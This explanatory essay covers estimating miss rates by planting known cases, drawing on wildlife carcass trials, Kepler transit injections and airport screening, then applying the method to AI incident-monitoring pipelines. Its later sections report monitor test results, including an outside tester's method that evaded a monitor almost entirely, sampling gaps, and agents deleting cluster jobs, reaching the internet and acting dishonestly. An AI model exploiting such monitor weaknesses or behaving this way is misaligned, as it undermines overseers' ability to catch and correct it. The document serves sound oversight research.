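Suppose carcasses disappear at a constant rate, half of them within 10 days, and searches are 30 days apart. Only one in eight of the animals that die just after a search will still be there at the next one. Those that die later have less time to disappear, so on average 42% of carcasses remain at the next search. GenEst, the US Geological Survey's software for these estimates, also allows p, the chance that searchers find a carcass that is still there, to change from one search to the next. This is sensible because a carcass that searchers have already missed is probably well hidden.

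### Pheasants in place of eagles

Carcasses of the species that matter most are often the hardest to obtain for planting. US law protects eagles, and other raptors (birds of prey) are hard to get, so most studies have used farmed game birds to measure how long large carcasses last. To test this substitution, Hallingstad and colleagues set out 239 raptor carcasses and 240 pheasant and mallard carcasses at six wind farms over a year and tracked each one for up to 56 days.

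The game birds disappeared much sooner than the raptors. In grassland, half the game birds were gone in about 8 days, and half the raptors in 74 to 185 days, depending on the season. In forest, with searches 30 days apart, the average chance of lasting until the next search was 19% for game birds and 46% to 67% for raptors.

When game birds are planted to stand in for dead raptors, the detectability ratio for this step is between 2.4 and 3.5 in forest. Correcting a raptor count there with game birds would overestimate the deaths by the same factor. In shrubland, the two kinds of bird lasted about equally long in three seasons out of four, so a correction from one habitat can be badly wrong in another.

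Hallingstad and colleagues then gathered results for 3,371 carcasses from 100 studies at 45 wind farms. They used the sites that had tested both raptors and game birds to build a model that predicts how long raptor carcasses last from how long game bird carcasses last. This seems to me the most useful idea in the wildlife work for people who plant cases in other fields.

 A few expensive, realistic cases measure the ratio, and cheap substitutes can then do the routine work.

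A substitute that works for measuring detection may be useless for measuring persistence. In the bat study, searchers looked for 682 artificial mice, 363 dead mice and 37 dead bats, and found all three about equally easily, though with only 37 bats a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. But scavengers don't eat artificial mice, so the researchers used real mice and bats to measure how long carcasses persisted. *Developing an efficient protocol for monitoring eagle fatalities at wind energy facilities* used hunters' decoys dressed in turkey feathers to imitate dead eagles, partly because the decoys, being inedible, would not attract scavengers to the turbines.

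### Simulated planets in telescope data

NASA's Kepler space telescope recorded the brightness of nearly 200,000 stars over about four years. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, which happens once per orbit and is called a transit. Kepler's software pipeline searches each star's record for at least three regular dips and reports a detection if their combined strength is more than 7.1 times the noise.

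To work out how common planets are, astronomers need to know how many their detection pipeline misses, which they measure by adding simulated transits to real data. In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues added the signal of one simulated planet to the pixel data of each of 146,295 stars and ran the pipeline as usual. It recovered 45,281 of the signals, or 31%.

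That percentage is almost useless by itself, because the researchers had deliberately included many signals too weak to detect. They wanted to see how detection improves as signals get stronger, so they plotted the share recovered against signal strength and fitted a curve,

p(m) = c × G(m; a, b),

where m is the expected signal strength, G is the cumulative gamma distribution (an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1) and c is the level at which detection stops improving. For stars with well-behaved noise and planets with orbits shorter than 350 days, they found a = 33.54, b = 0.2478 and c = 97.31%. These values give the following detection probabilities.

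| Expected signal strength | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | 20% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 9 | 68% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 12 | 96% |

Even an ideal search would detect only half the signals whose true strength is exactly at the threshold, because noise pushes as many below it as above it. Kepler's pipeline detects fewer than half, partly because it tests a limited grid of orbital periods and transit times, which seldom includes a signal's exact values.

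### Why a curve is better than an average

Suppose 100 planets produce signals of strength 12 and another 300 produce signals of strength 8. The pipeline finds 96 of the strong ones and 126 of the weak ones, for a total of 222. Dividing each group by its own detection probability gives 96/0.96 + 126/0.42, which is the correct total of 400. Dividing all 222 by the overall recovery rate of 31% gives 716. A researcher who had injected only strong signals, and measured a rate of 96%, would get 231. Both rates depend on which signals the researcher injected.

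With a curve p(m) that gives the chance of detecting a signal of strength m, each planet found at that strength counts as 1/p(m) planets, itself plus the similar ones the search probably missed. This is the same as estimating easy, medium and hard faults separately, but with very narrow classes. The method suits Kepler because the pipeline measures the strength of every signal it detects, so the injected signals only have to cover the range of strengths.

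The curve isn't useful for signals so weak that the pipeline almost never finds them. If p(m) is 1%, a single detection raises the estimated number of such planets from 0 to 100.

Detection also depends on more than signal strength. Christiansen and colleagues found that the detection rate for strong signals levelled off at 95–96% for shorter orbits and 87–91% for the longest. The rate reached 97% for stars with steady brightness and 90% for more variable ones. They advise astronomers to measure the detection rate for the kind of planet being studied, or to exclude the variable stars.

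Injecting one planet per star hides such differences by averaging over them. A companion experiment injected roughly 600,000 signals into each of about 100 stars, which is how the team identified the kind of noise that mattered most. It skipped the early stages of the pipeline to save computing time.

The curve also has to match the software and the measure of signal strength. Detection fell in one version of the pipeline and recovered in the next, so a curve from one version can't correct a catalogue made with another. *The California-Kepler Survey. III* (2017) fitted its own curve to an earlier set of injections, using a different measure, and the result was 15–25% lower than the published curve.

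After detection, another program decides which signals are planets and which are false positives. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VII* (2015) tested this stage on 42,264 injected signals that an earlier pipeline had detected. The program passed about 90% of the weakest signals and about 98% of the strongest. As the catalogue notes, a program that passed everything would score 100%, so the test also needs signals that the program should reject. For the 2020 experiment, the team injected almost 44,000 signals that imitated pairs of stars eclipsing each other, which can look like planets.

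### Physics supplies the shape of the signal

This works because astronomers know what a transit looks like, whereas no comparable theory describes what a programmer's next mistake will look like. The depth of the dip depends on how much of the star's disc the planet covers, which for the Earth crossing the Sun is about 0.008%. The size of the star and the planet's orbit determine how long the dip lasts and when it happens again. The simulated dips are added to real data, so the noise around them is real. Some of the simulated planets were impossibly large, but this did little harm because the pipeline responds only to the dip.

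The simulations are still simpler than real planetary systems. Each star received only one injected planet, with a circular orbit. When a star has several planets, the pipeline finds the strongest signal, removes the data around its transits and searches the rest. Removing that data can make the remaining planets harder to detect, and an experiment with one injected planet per star can't fully measure this effect.

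### Imaginary weapons in real luggage

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb. Threat image projection, which many countries require, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds and then learns whether the threat was artificial, much as SAGE tested its radar operators. Airports judge screeners by their hit rate, which is the number of projected threats they find divided by the number shown. Under European rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

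Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where the hit rate was 88%. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the object appeared to pass through something else in the bag or lay where no attacker would put it. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

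Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would find. If the screeners had found every unrealistic image, their hit rate on the others would have been about 82%, which means missing 18% of threats instead of 12%. That correction still relies on the judgement of people who have rarely seen a real bomb in an X-ray image. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in certification tests.

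### Searchers miss more when targets are rare

Another difficulty, which realistic images would not remove, is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment with X-ray images of luggage, miss rates rose from 20% when half the bags contained a target to 46% when 2% did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the effect in trained screeners as well.

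Rarity mostly changes how much evidence people want before they answer yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering no, with no consistent change in the ability to tell targets from other objects. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be exaggerated. In the standard model of such decisions, a searcher might find 89% of targets and raise false alarms on 11% of other images. If the same searcher becomes more cautious but can still distinguish targets equally well, those figures might fall to 71% and 3%, which means the share of targets missed rises from 11% to 29%.

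Planting makes targets less rare, so it can change the performance it is supposed to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained a target, which was the same letter in four fifths of them. Detection of that letter in the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra trials.

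Projecting threats all the time may therefore improve an airport's screening as well as measure it, but the measurement applies only while the projections continue. If screeners find 80% of threats with projection and 70% without it, a one-month trial will overestimate the detection rate for the rest of the year. The error is harder to notice when the airport projects only some kinds of threat. Screeners may then find 80% of guns, planted and real, but still only 70% of the weapons that nobody thought to project.

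People can easily miss rare kinds of target even when other targets are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The benefit of planting outside the laboratory is less clear. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies in an earlier series worked. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, though their task produced hardly any false alarms to begin with. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people read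 each scan.

Planting only a few cases at a time disturbs the search less. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report, describes how researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. However, collecting 50 results this way takes most of a year.

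### What makes a planted case informative

Planting works best in these fields when somebody knows what a real case looks like. Astronomers can calculate what a planet would look like in their data, and planets don't change in response to the search. Biologists can often use the animal itself, and *A review of raptor carcass persistence trials* recommends fresh carcasses of the same species or a closely related group. Airports are in the weakest position because, although they can X-ray a real gun, an attacker may choose a weapon that resembles nothing in the image library.

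The planted case must also enter before the first stage at which a real one could be lost. A weapon image added after the X-ray machine has scanned the bag can't show whether the machine would have produced a clear picture of a real weapon. A carcass set out an hour before a search shows how good the searchers are, but not how many carcasses foxes have already taken, so biologists run a separate trial to measure how long carcasses remain. Kepler's pixel-level injections test both the measurement of brightness and the search for dips, while injections into the finished brightness record test only the search.

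Searchers must not be able to tell which cases are planted. If nothing in the data marks the planted signals, software needs no further precautions, and it can process any number of them exactly as it processes real data. Early in the Kepler mission, people judged planet candidates by eye. Christiansen and colleagues describe replacing these reviewers with software as the most important step towards measuring how much the process missed.

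It takes some work to keep people from knowing which cases are planted. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Ultrasonic Acoustic Deterrent for Reducing Bat Fatalities*, searchers never knew which turbines had planted carcasses or how many there were. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine screeners whether a noise or a short delay ever gave a projected image away, and all nine said no. By contrast, the people looking for feathered eagle decoys knew they were being tested and may have searched more carefully than usual.

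## How could known failures be planted in an AI incident-detection pipeline?

The operator of an AI system can plant a known failure at almost any stage of the pipeline, which runs through logging, sampling, flagging, filtering, human review and recording. As with the carcasses planted at wind farms, a planted failure tests only the stages after the point where it enters.

### What to plant

The earliest place to plant a failure is in the AI system itself. The operator trains a model to misbehave, perhaps by deleting files it was told to keep, and gives it ordinary work. The misbehaviour really happens, so this tests whether the logging software captures it. Only this kind of planted case can reveal a gap in the log, such as a tool whose commands leave no trace. It is also the most expensive and dangerous kind. The model has to work on a copy of the real systems, where it can do no damage,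 and the copy may produce different logs. Somebody must also check what the model did in each session, because it may not misbehave every time.

Fabricating a record of an agent's session takes much less work. Someone writes a transcript in which the agent misbehaves and adds it to the stored log. No actual misbehavior occurs, and the operator can plant thousands of these records. A fabricated record tests sampling and every later stage, but not logging, because whoever wrote it chose its contents.

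A mock user complaint sent to a support desk or reporting form bypasses the monitor and tests whether staff read it, take it seriously and record it. A test report placed directly in a reviewer's queue tests only the review and recording steps.

LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny movements of mirrors, plants simulated signals in two ways, which Biwer, Barker and colleagues describe in *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (2016). A "hardware injection" pushes on a mirror to imitate a passing wave, which tests the detector and the analysis together. A "software injection" adds a simulated signal to the data during the analysis. LIGO uses software injections when it needs large numbers, and checks them with hardware injections. An AI operator could likewise use a few sessions with a misbehaving model to check the results from thousands of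 fabricated records.

### A pipeline that finds 30%

Suppose an operator samples 60% of sessions, the monitor flags 80% of the bad ones it reads, 70% of those flags survive filtering, and reviewers recognise 90% of the bad sessions that reach them. Assume that logging and recording lose nothing. Of 100 bad sessions, 60 enter the sample, 48 get a flag, about 34 survive filtering and about 30 enter the count:

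0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.30.

The pipeline misses 70% of failures, although its monitor alone scores 80%. The table shows what the operator would measure by planting cases at different points.

| Where the planted case enters | What the operator plants | Stages measured | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The working AI system | A model trained to misbehave | All | 30% |
| The stored log | A fabricated session record | Sampling onward | 30% |
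| The sample, before the monitor reads it | A fabricated session record | Flagging onward | 50% |
| The flagged records, before filtering | A fabricated record with a flag | Filtering onward | 63% |
| A reviewer's queue | A test report | Review and recording | 90% |

All five figures are correct for the stages they cover, so a published detection rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows at which stage the planted cases entered the pipeline.

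### Why multiplying stage rates can mislead

Epidemiologists use similar arithmetic to estimate how many people catch a disease. In *The burden of legionnaires’ disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017*, a case enters the official count only if the patient seeks medical care, is correctly diagnosed and has a doctor or laboratory that reports it. The study corrects for each step by multiplying the count by 1/x, where x is the chance of reaching the next step. For the AI pipeline above, the combined factor would be 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

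The study took its probabilities from a mixture of Belgian data and published research, so different steps may rest on different patients. This can cause errors when the same cases are hard at several steps. Suppose half of an AI system's bad sessions are blatant and half are subtle, with these rates at each stage:

| Stage | Blatant sessions | Subtle sessions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the session | 100% | 60% | 80% |
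| Flag survives filtering | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Reviewer recognises the failure | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Session passes all three | 95% | 22% | 58% |

The averages match those in the worked example. Multiplying them gives 50%, but the combined detection rate before sampling is 58%. The monitor misses many of the subtle sessions, so the filter and the reviewers receive mostly blatant ones and do better than their averages. With 60% sampling, the pipeline finds 35% of bad sessions rather than the 30% the averages imply.

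The error can also go the other way. A filter that removes near-duplicates might drop more blatant failures than subtle ones, if blatant failures tend to recur in almost identical form. Swapping the filter's rates for blatant and subtle failures leaves every average unchanged, but the pipeline then finds only 27% of failures.

Multiplying the stages' rates gives the right answer if the operator measures each rate on bad sessions that have survived all the earlier stages. The most readily available rate may cover all flags instead. Suppose 1,000 flags include 50 bad sessions, and the filter keeps 35 of those and 65 harmless ones. The operator's statistics will show that 10% of flags survive, but the calculation needs the survival rate for bad sessions, which is 70%.

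Sending each planted case through the whole pipeline avoids the problem, because the share found already reflects cases that are hard for more than one stage. The result can still mislead if the mix of planted cases is unrepresentative. For example, if every planted session were blatant, the pipeline in the table would find 57% of them.

An end-to-end test can also reveal losses between stages. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center sends mock criminal cases through its laboratory. In one of these cases, a drugs submission form had a box ticked to request fingerprint work as well. The supervisor and the analyst both overlooked it, and the drug analysis went ahead, which voided the fingerprint request. Separate tests of the drug and fingerprint sections would probably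 not have exposed this error.

The operator can measure both the overall detection rate and the rate at each stage by recording how far each planted case gets. Random sampling takes the same share of blatant and subtle sessions, so the operator can plant cases after sampling and multiply the detection rate by the known 60% sampling rate. This requires fewer planted cases for the same precision. If the operator plants 100 cases before sampling and finds 30, the 95% interval for the overall detection probability is 21% to 40%. If the operator plants 100 after sampling and finds 50, the estimate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to 24% to 36%. This method fails if the operator chooses sessions by how risky they look.

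### Designing the test

Before planting anything, the operator should write down which failures the test covers. *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates* (2026) tested a LIGO search on five planted signals that imitated spinning neutron stars, and the search found four. The fifth imitated a star slowing down at a rate well outside the search's range, so the search found 80% of the planted signals but 100% of those within its range. An operator who plants leaks of personal data when the monitor looks only for sabotage must likewise decide whether to include the leaks in the detection rate, and should do so before seeing the result. The operator also has to define what counts as one failure, since a session in which an agent deletes 50 files could count as one or 50.

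A test with planted failures also needs a definition of success. Houston's laboratory had completed 901 mock cases by the end of 2018 and rated them all satisfactory. It could rate a case satisfactory even if a fingerprint search did not list the right person, because the examiner had not overlooked a match. That is a fair way to assess an examiner, but someone measuring the whole pipeline should count the case as a miss.

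Within the chosen class, the planted cases should match the real mix of failures, and existing test sets may be a poor guide to that mix. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares its catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. Every InjecAgent case hides an attacker's instruction in material that the agent reads, but 92 of the registry's records describe failures with no attacker, including destructive commands that agents ran without being hijacked. Planting only InjecAgent's cases would leave the detection rate for such failures unmeasured.

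The registry doesn't supply the real mix either, because it contains only what became public. An operator could estimate the mix by carefully reviewing a random sample of its own sessions. If bad sessions are too rare for that, the operator could report the miss fraction under several plausible mixes.

Reviewers must not know which cases are planted. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that announced tests of forensic laboratories differ from routine work in their packaging and paperwork, and may inflate accuracy. In Houston, a separate quality team prepares mock cases and submits them under the names of consenting police officers. Analysts still recognised 51 of the 901 mock cases. Some forms had suspiciously neat handwriting, several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers, and one gun came from the laboratory's own reference collection. In an AI pipeline, similar clues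 might be round timestamps, accounts with no history, or a batch of transcripts in the same style.

The laboratory rewards analysts with a gift card for spotting a mock case and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. Their explanations help the quality team make better mock cases. But Hundl and colleagues report that the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme. People on the lookout for tests may examine everything more carefully. An AI operator could instead wait until the test is over to ask reviewers which cases they suspected, then calculate the detection probability with and without those cases.

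Planted cases should also be a small share of the work, since people are more likely to spot a target when targets are common. Houston aims for planted cases to make up about 5% of each section's completed cases. In one LIGO search, reported in *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010), a small team planted unmarked signals. The analysts knew only that there would be "a small number (possibly zero)" of them, so they could not assume that a candidate they found was planted.

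The operator also has to set the observation window in advance. Houston had submitted 973 mock cases by the end of 2018, and 72 were still open. Treating those as failures would lower its success rate from 100% to 93% only because of when the cases were counted. If reviewers have 30 days to find a failure, the operator should stop planting failures 30 days before the test ends, so that every case gets the full 30 days.

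Before counting a planted case as missed, somebody should check that it contained a detectable failure. One of Houston's mock cases was a cigarette dipped in PCP, but it held too little of the drug for the laboratory to detect. LIGO's injection system sometimes cut out at one site, and Biwer and colleagues describe using a light sensor to measure the signal that actually went in.

Afterwards, the operator must remove the planted cases from the record. *Search for gravitational waves from twelve young supernova remnants* (2020) picked up one of LIGO's own planted signals while searching the remnant G330.2+1.0. LIGO keeps a catalogue of its planted signals, which makes such mistakes easier to identify. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), the public data include a timeline marking each second that contains a planted signal, so users can exclude those periods.

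An AI operator may have to remove planted failures from the incident count, published statistics and the data used to retrain the monitor. A monitor retrained on planted failures may learn to recognise them, and the next test would then overstate how well it finds real failures.

The planting team has to intercept a planted case before it leads to anything that is hard to undo, such as closing a customer's account or notifying an outside authority. The test therefore leaves out any later steps. Houston, for example, keeps its mock DNA profiles out of the national database, so its DNA programme covers only analysis and interpretation.

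Finally, the operator should publish false positives beside the miss fraction, because a monitor could avoid misses simply by flagging everything. Suppose a system runs 100,000 sessions, 100 of them bad, and the monitor reads a random 60%. If it detects 80% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it flags 48 bad sessions and about 600 harmless ones. A lower threshold might raise those rates to 95% and 5%, so that it flags 57 bad sessions and about 3,000 harmless ones. The monitor would then catch nine more bad sessions but add about 2,400 false positives, and a harsher filter or a tired reviewer could easily miss those nine.

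### Which pipelines allow planting

Developers, deployers, regulators and the compilers of public databases all count AI incidents, but they control different parts of the path.

| Pipeline | What somebody can plant | What planting can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's internal monitoring | Misbehaving models, fabricated records, test reports | Detection of failures unlike any the developer has imagined |
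| A deployer's complaint channel | Mock complaints | How many affected users complain |
| A regulator's reporting scheme | A test report, if the regulator authorises it | How many incidents companies notice and report |
| A public database built from news | Nothing, without deceiving the public | Every stage |

A developer controls every stage of its internal monitoring, so it can plant known failures at any of them. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with fabricated transcripts, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. In the worked example, the monitors flag 80% of the planted failures, and 56% reach a person.

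OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This resembles comparing two searches and shares that method's usual weakness. GovAI points out that outsiders learn little from the result if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of fabricated attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. If the monitored outputs are chosen at random, multiplying the three gives the end-to-end rate, and the example becomes 0.6 × 0.56 × 0.9, or about 0.30. GovAI also recommends that companies report the delay between an attack and its detection, and that the fabricated attacks resemble real ones.

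A deployer, a company that offers an AI system to its customers, often learns of failures from complaints, so it can plant mock complaints that only a few managers know about. Outsiders can sometimes do this too. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X, formerly Twitter. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others when monitoring ended after three weeks.

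A deployer needs to test each channel separately, because an overall removal rate of 50% would describe neither. The 25 images in each group came from only five accounts, so they are weaker evidence than 25 unrelated complaints. Conditions have also changed, because since 19 May 2026 US law has required platforms to have systems that remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report (Hindi, 2026).

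The researchers used invented people, limited how many users would see the posts, and chose a platform without volunteer moderators. Those precautions matter because a mock complaint about an AI system can also take staff time away from people in real trouble.

Mock complaints measure what happens after somebody complains. If only 5% of affected users complain, a channel that records 80% of complaints will record 4% of failures. To estimate the share of affected users who complain, the deployer could review a random sample of sessions for failures and check how many of the users affected had complained.

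A regulator observes failures less directly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, AI-specific reporting duties existed in law only in the European Union, California and New York, whose law takes effect in 2027. The two state laws cover only a few frontier developers and the most serious kinds of event.

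A company that invented a catastrophe for an official report would deceive the regulator and might start an investigation. The regulator could authorise a test report that only a few of its staff knew about, but this would measure only how it handles the reports it receives. More incidents may well be lost before that, when companies don't notice them or decide that they fall outside the legal definition. A regulator could learn about those losses by requiring companies to plant failures in their own pipelines and disclose the results.

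### Using a list of known incidents

Planting false harms in the press to test a news-based database would be dishonest, but testers can instead use a reference list, a set of real incidents from an independent source. For example, if they collect 40 court cases about harm from AI systems and the database contains 24 of them, its estimated detection probability is 60%. This method is capture-recapture, with the court records as one of the two searches.

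Court records leave out harms that nobody noticed or traced to an AI system. They also leave out victims who couldn't afford to sue, disputes settled privately before anyone filed a claim, and small harms spread over many people. Recent incidents may be missing because lawsuits take time.

Many of the same harms are unlikely to appear in the news. Mengesha and colleagues say that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over chronic and diffuse ones. Press coverage and lawsuits can also concern the same events. Mengesha and colleagues describe wrongful-death suits that followed prominent news stories about people who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots.

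This overlap can make a database look far more complete than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, of which 40 reach court. The database contains 24 of those 40 and 48 of the other 960, or 72 in all. That is about 7% of the harms, but checking the database against the court cases alone would give 60%. Dividing 72 by 0.6 would then give an estimated total of 120 harms instead of 1,000.

A reference list is even less independent if the database's compilers searched it. The Agent Incident Registry drew on 17 kinds of source, including press, legal and regulatory records, so a list of court cases would partly test the registry against its own sources. Evaluators must first exclude the registry entries that the compilers found through court records.

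Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates, leaving 487 records. They explain that these duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events the registry missed because nobody disclosed or found them, since those 17 sources overlap and are not random samples. The counts also partly reflect who publishes, and one independent research site supplies the largest block of records. Kumar and colleagues state that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy".

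Even an accurate detection rate for incidents would not give the share of harms that a database records, because one entry may describe harm to one person or to thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. If the database had lacked one of the 12 entries, it could have missed almost none of the 2025 cases or nearly all of them, depending on which entry was missing.

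A reference list can still give a minimum for the share of incidents a database misses. If the database lacks 40% of the incidents in court records, and incidents outside the courts are harder for its compilers to find, then it misses at least about 40% of all incidents, apart from sampling error.

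## What has been measured by planting AI misbehaviour?

As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about how well they monitor the AI agents they use internally. These agents write code, do safety research and help train new models. The monitors work offline, reading the record of a session after the agent has acted. Researchers have also built public sets of planted misbehaviour for comparing monitors and auditing tools.

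### What Anthropic's monitors flag

Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview includes test results for two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. One reads only what an agent writes, including its reasoning. The other also reads the instructions and earlier steps that the agent was responding to.

The table gives results for the second monitor, which Anthropic tested in an early version and in a later one that reasons before it decides. The last two test sets are existing benchmarks.

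| Cases | Number | Early version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | – | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts that staff made in an exercise | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Real internal transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| An outside tester's best method of attack | – | About 0% | About 0% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench | 69 | 70% | 93% |
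| MonitorBench Hard | 20, with 3 runs each | 90% | 87% |

The outside tester worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, and spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring. The later monitor flagged every synthetic transcript but almost nothing that used the tester's best method. Its measured detection probability could therefore fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on which transcripts are planted. If one real failure in ten resembled the attacks that used the tester's best method, the monitor would miss about 10% of failures even if it caught all the others. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview could not reliably exploit such weaknesses.

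The other monitor flagged 96% of the conversations in one test set, but only 72% of single passages of reasoning that researchers had generated by asking a model to play a misaligned character. The two sets differ in content, but a conversation also gives the monitor several chances to flag something. If a conversation contained three such passages, and the monitor judged each independently, it would flag at least one of them 98% of the time (1 − 0.28³). A monitor that misses one passage is probably more likely to miss the next, so the true figure would be lower.

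### From the flag to the reviewer

Anthropic has reported how many planted transcripts reached human review in one small test, which qualifies GovAI's criticism that it does not report this figure. Anthropic put the five transcripts from the staff exercise into a day's ordinary traffic. The second stage of the pipeline, which filters the flags and summarises the most worrying sessions for researchers, surfaced four of them. This stage discards 95% of all flags, so keeping four of the five is a good sign. But with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share surfaced runs from 28% to 99.5%.

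Anthropic did not run a similar test on flags from the other monitor. It also changes the filters regularly without measuring how each change affects detection.

Some real incidents also tested this stage. The pipeline surfaced several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took during internal use, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. In two other incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, so a test of the monitor alone would have counted them as successes, but the second stage surfaced neither.

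In the last step, staff investigate after somebody notices something strange. Anthropic has not evaluated how well these investigations identify misaligned behaviour. It expects them to catch blatant cases, but perhaps not subtle ones.

### How much of the traffic the monitors read

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an article on the blog ai.rud.is, summarises the company's next set of figures. The second monitor checks 25% of the significant actions agents take through common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest.

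These rates apply to individual exchanges, and a long session may contain hundreds of them. If the software samples each exchange independently with probability s, and the misbehaviour is visible in m exchanges, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

| Exchanges in which the misbehaviour is visible | 25% sampling | 0.2% sampling | 0.02% sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
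| 1 | 25% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 94% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 18% | 2% |

According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its assessment of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a failure is visible in ten exchanges, a monitor sampling at that rate has only about a 2% chance of catching it, even if it flags everything it reads. The other monitor may do better because it reads 5% of the passages that combine extended reasoning with tool use. If the failure is visible in ten such passages, the chance of catching it would be at most 40%.

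In another incident, an agent whose traffic was not monitored deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out because of the deletion itself. Fabricated transcripts would not have revealed that the log was missing this agent's traffic.

Planting would have been much more useful against another problem the article describes. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million exchanges with contractors who give feedback on the models' answers ran without the classifiers meant to block dangerous biology. Sending one obviously dangerous test request through that channel each week would probably have revealed the problem within days. It wouldn't have mattered if the test request was easier to detect than a real one, because the classifiers weren't running at all.

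The coverage figures may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Known real incidents can also test a search. Anthropic searched old records for cases where its models had reached the real internet during tests and affected outside parties. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed.

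The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents again.

Finding four out of four is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a search that misses 53% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also already knew about the four incidents when it widened the search, so the test wasn't blind.

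### What OpenAI reports

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran its monitor for five months on tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke or imitate misbehaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert.

The monitor also flagged everything that employees had reported, but the strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. If employees had made 10 reports and the monitor flagged them all, it could still be missing up to 26% of the cases that employees would report. With 100 reports, the limit would be 3%.

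The red-teaming alerts are closer to fault seeding. The detection rate for planted cases would be the share of staff's red-team conversations that the monitor flagged. A count of alerts gives only the number flagged, so calculating the rate also requires the number of conversations staff ran.

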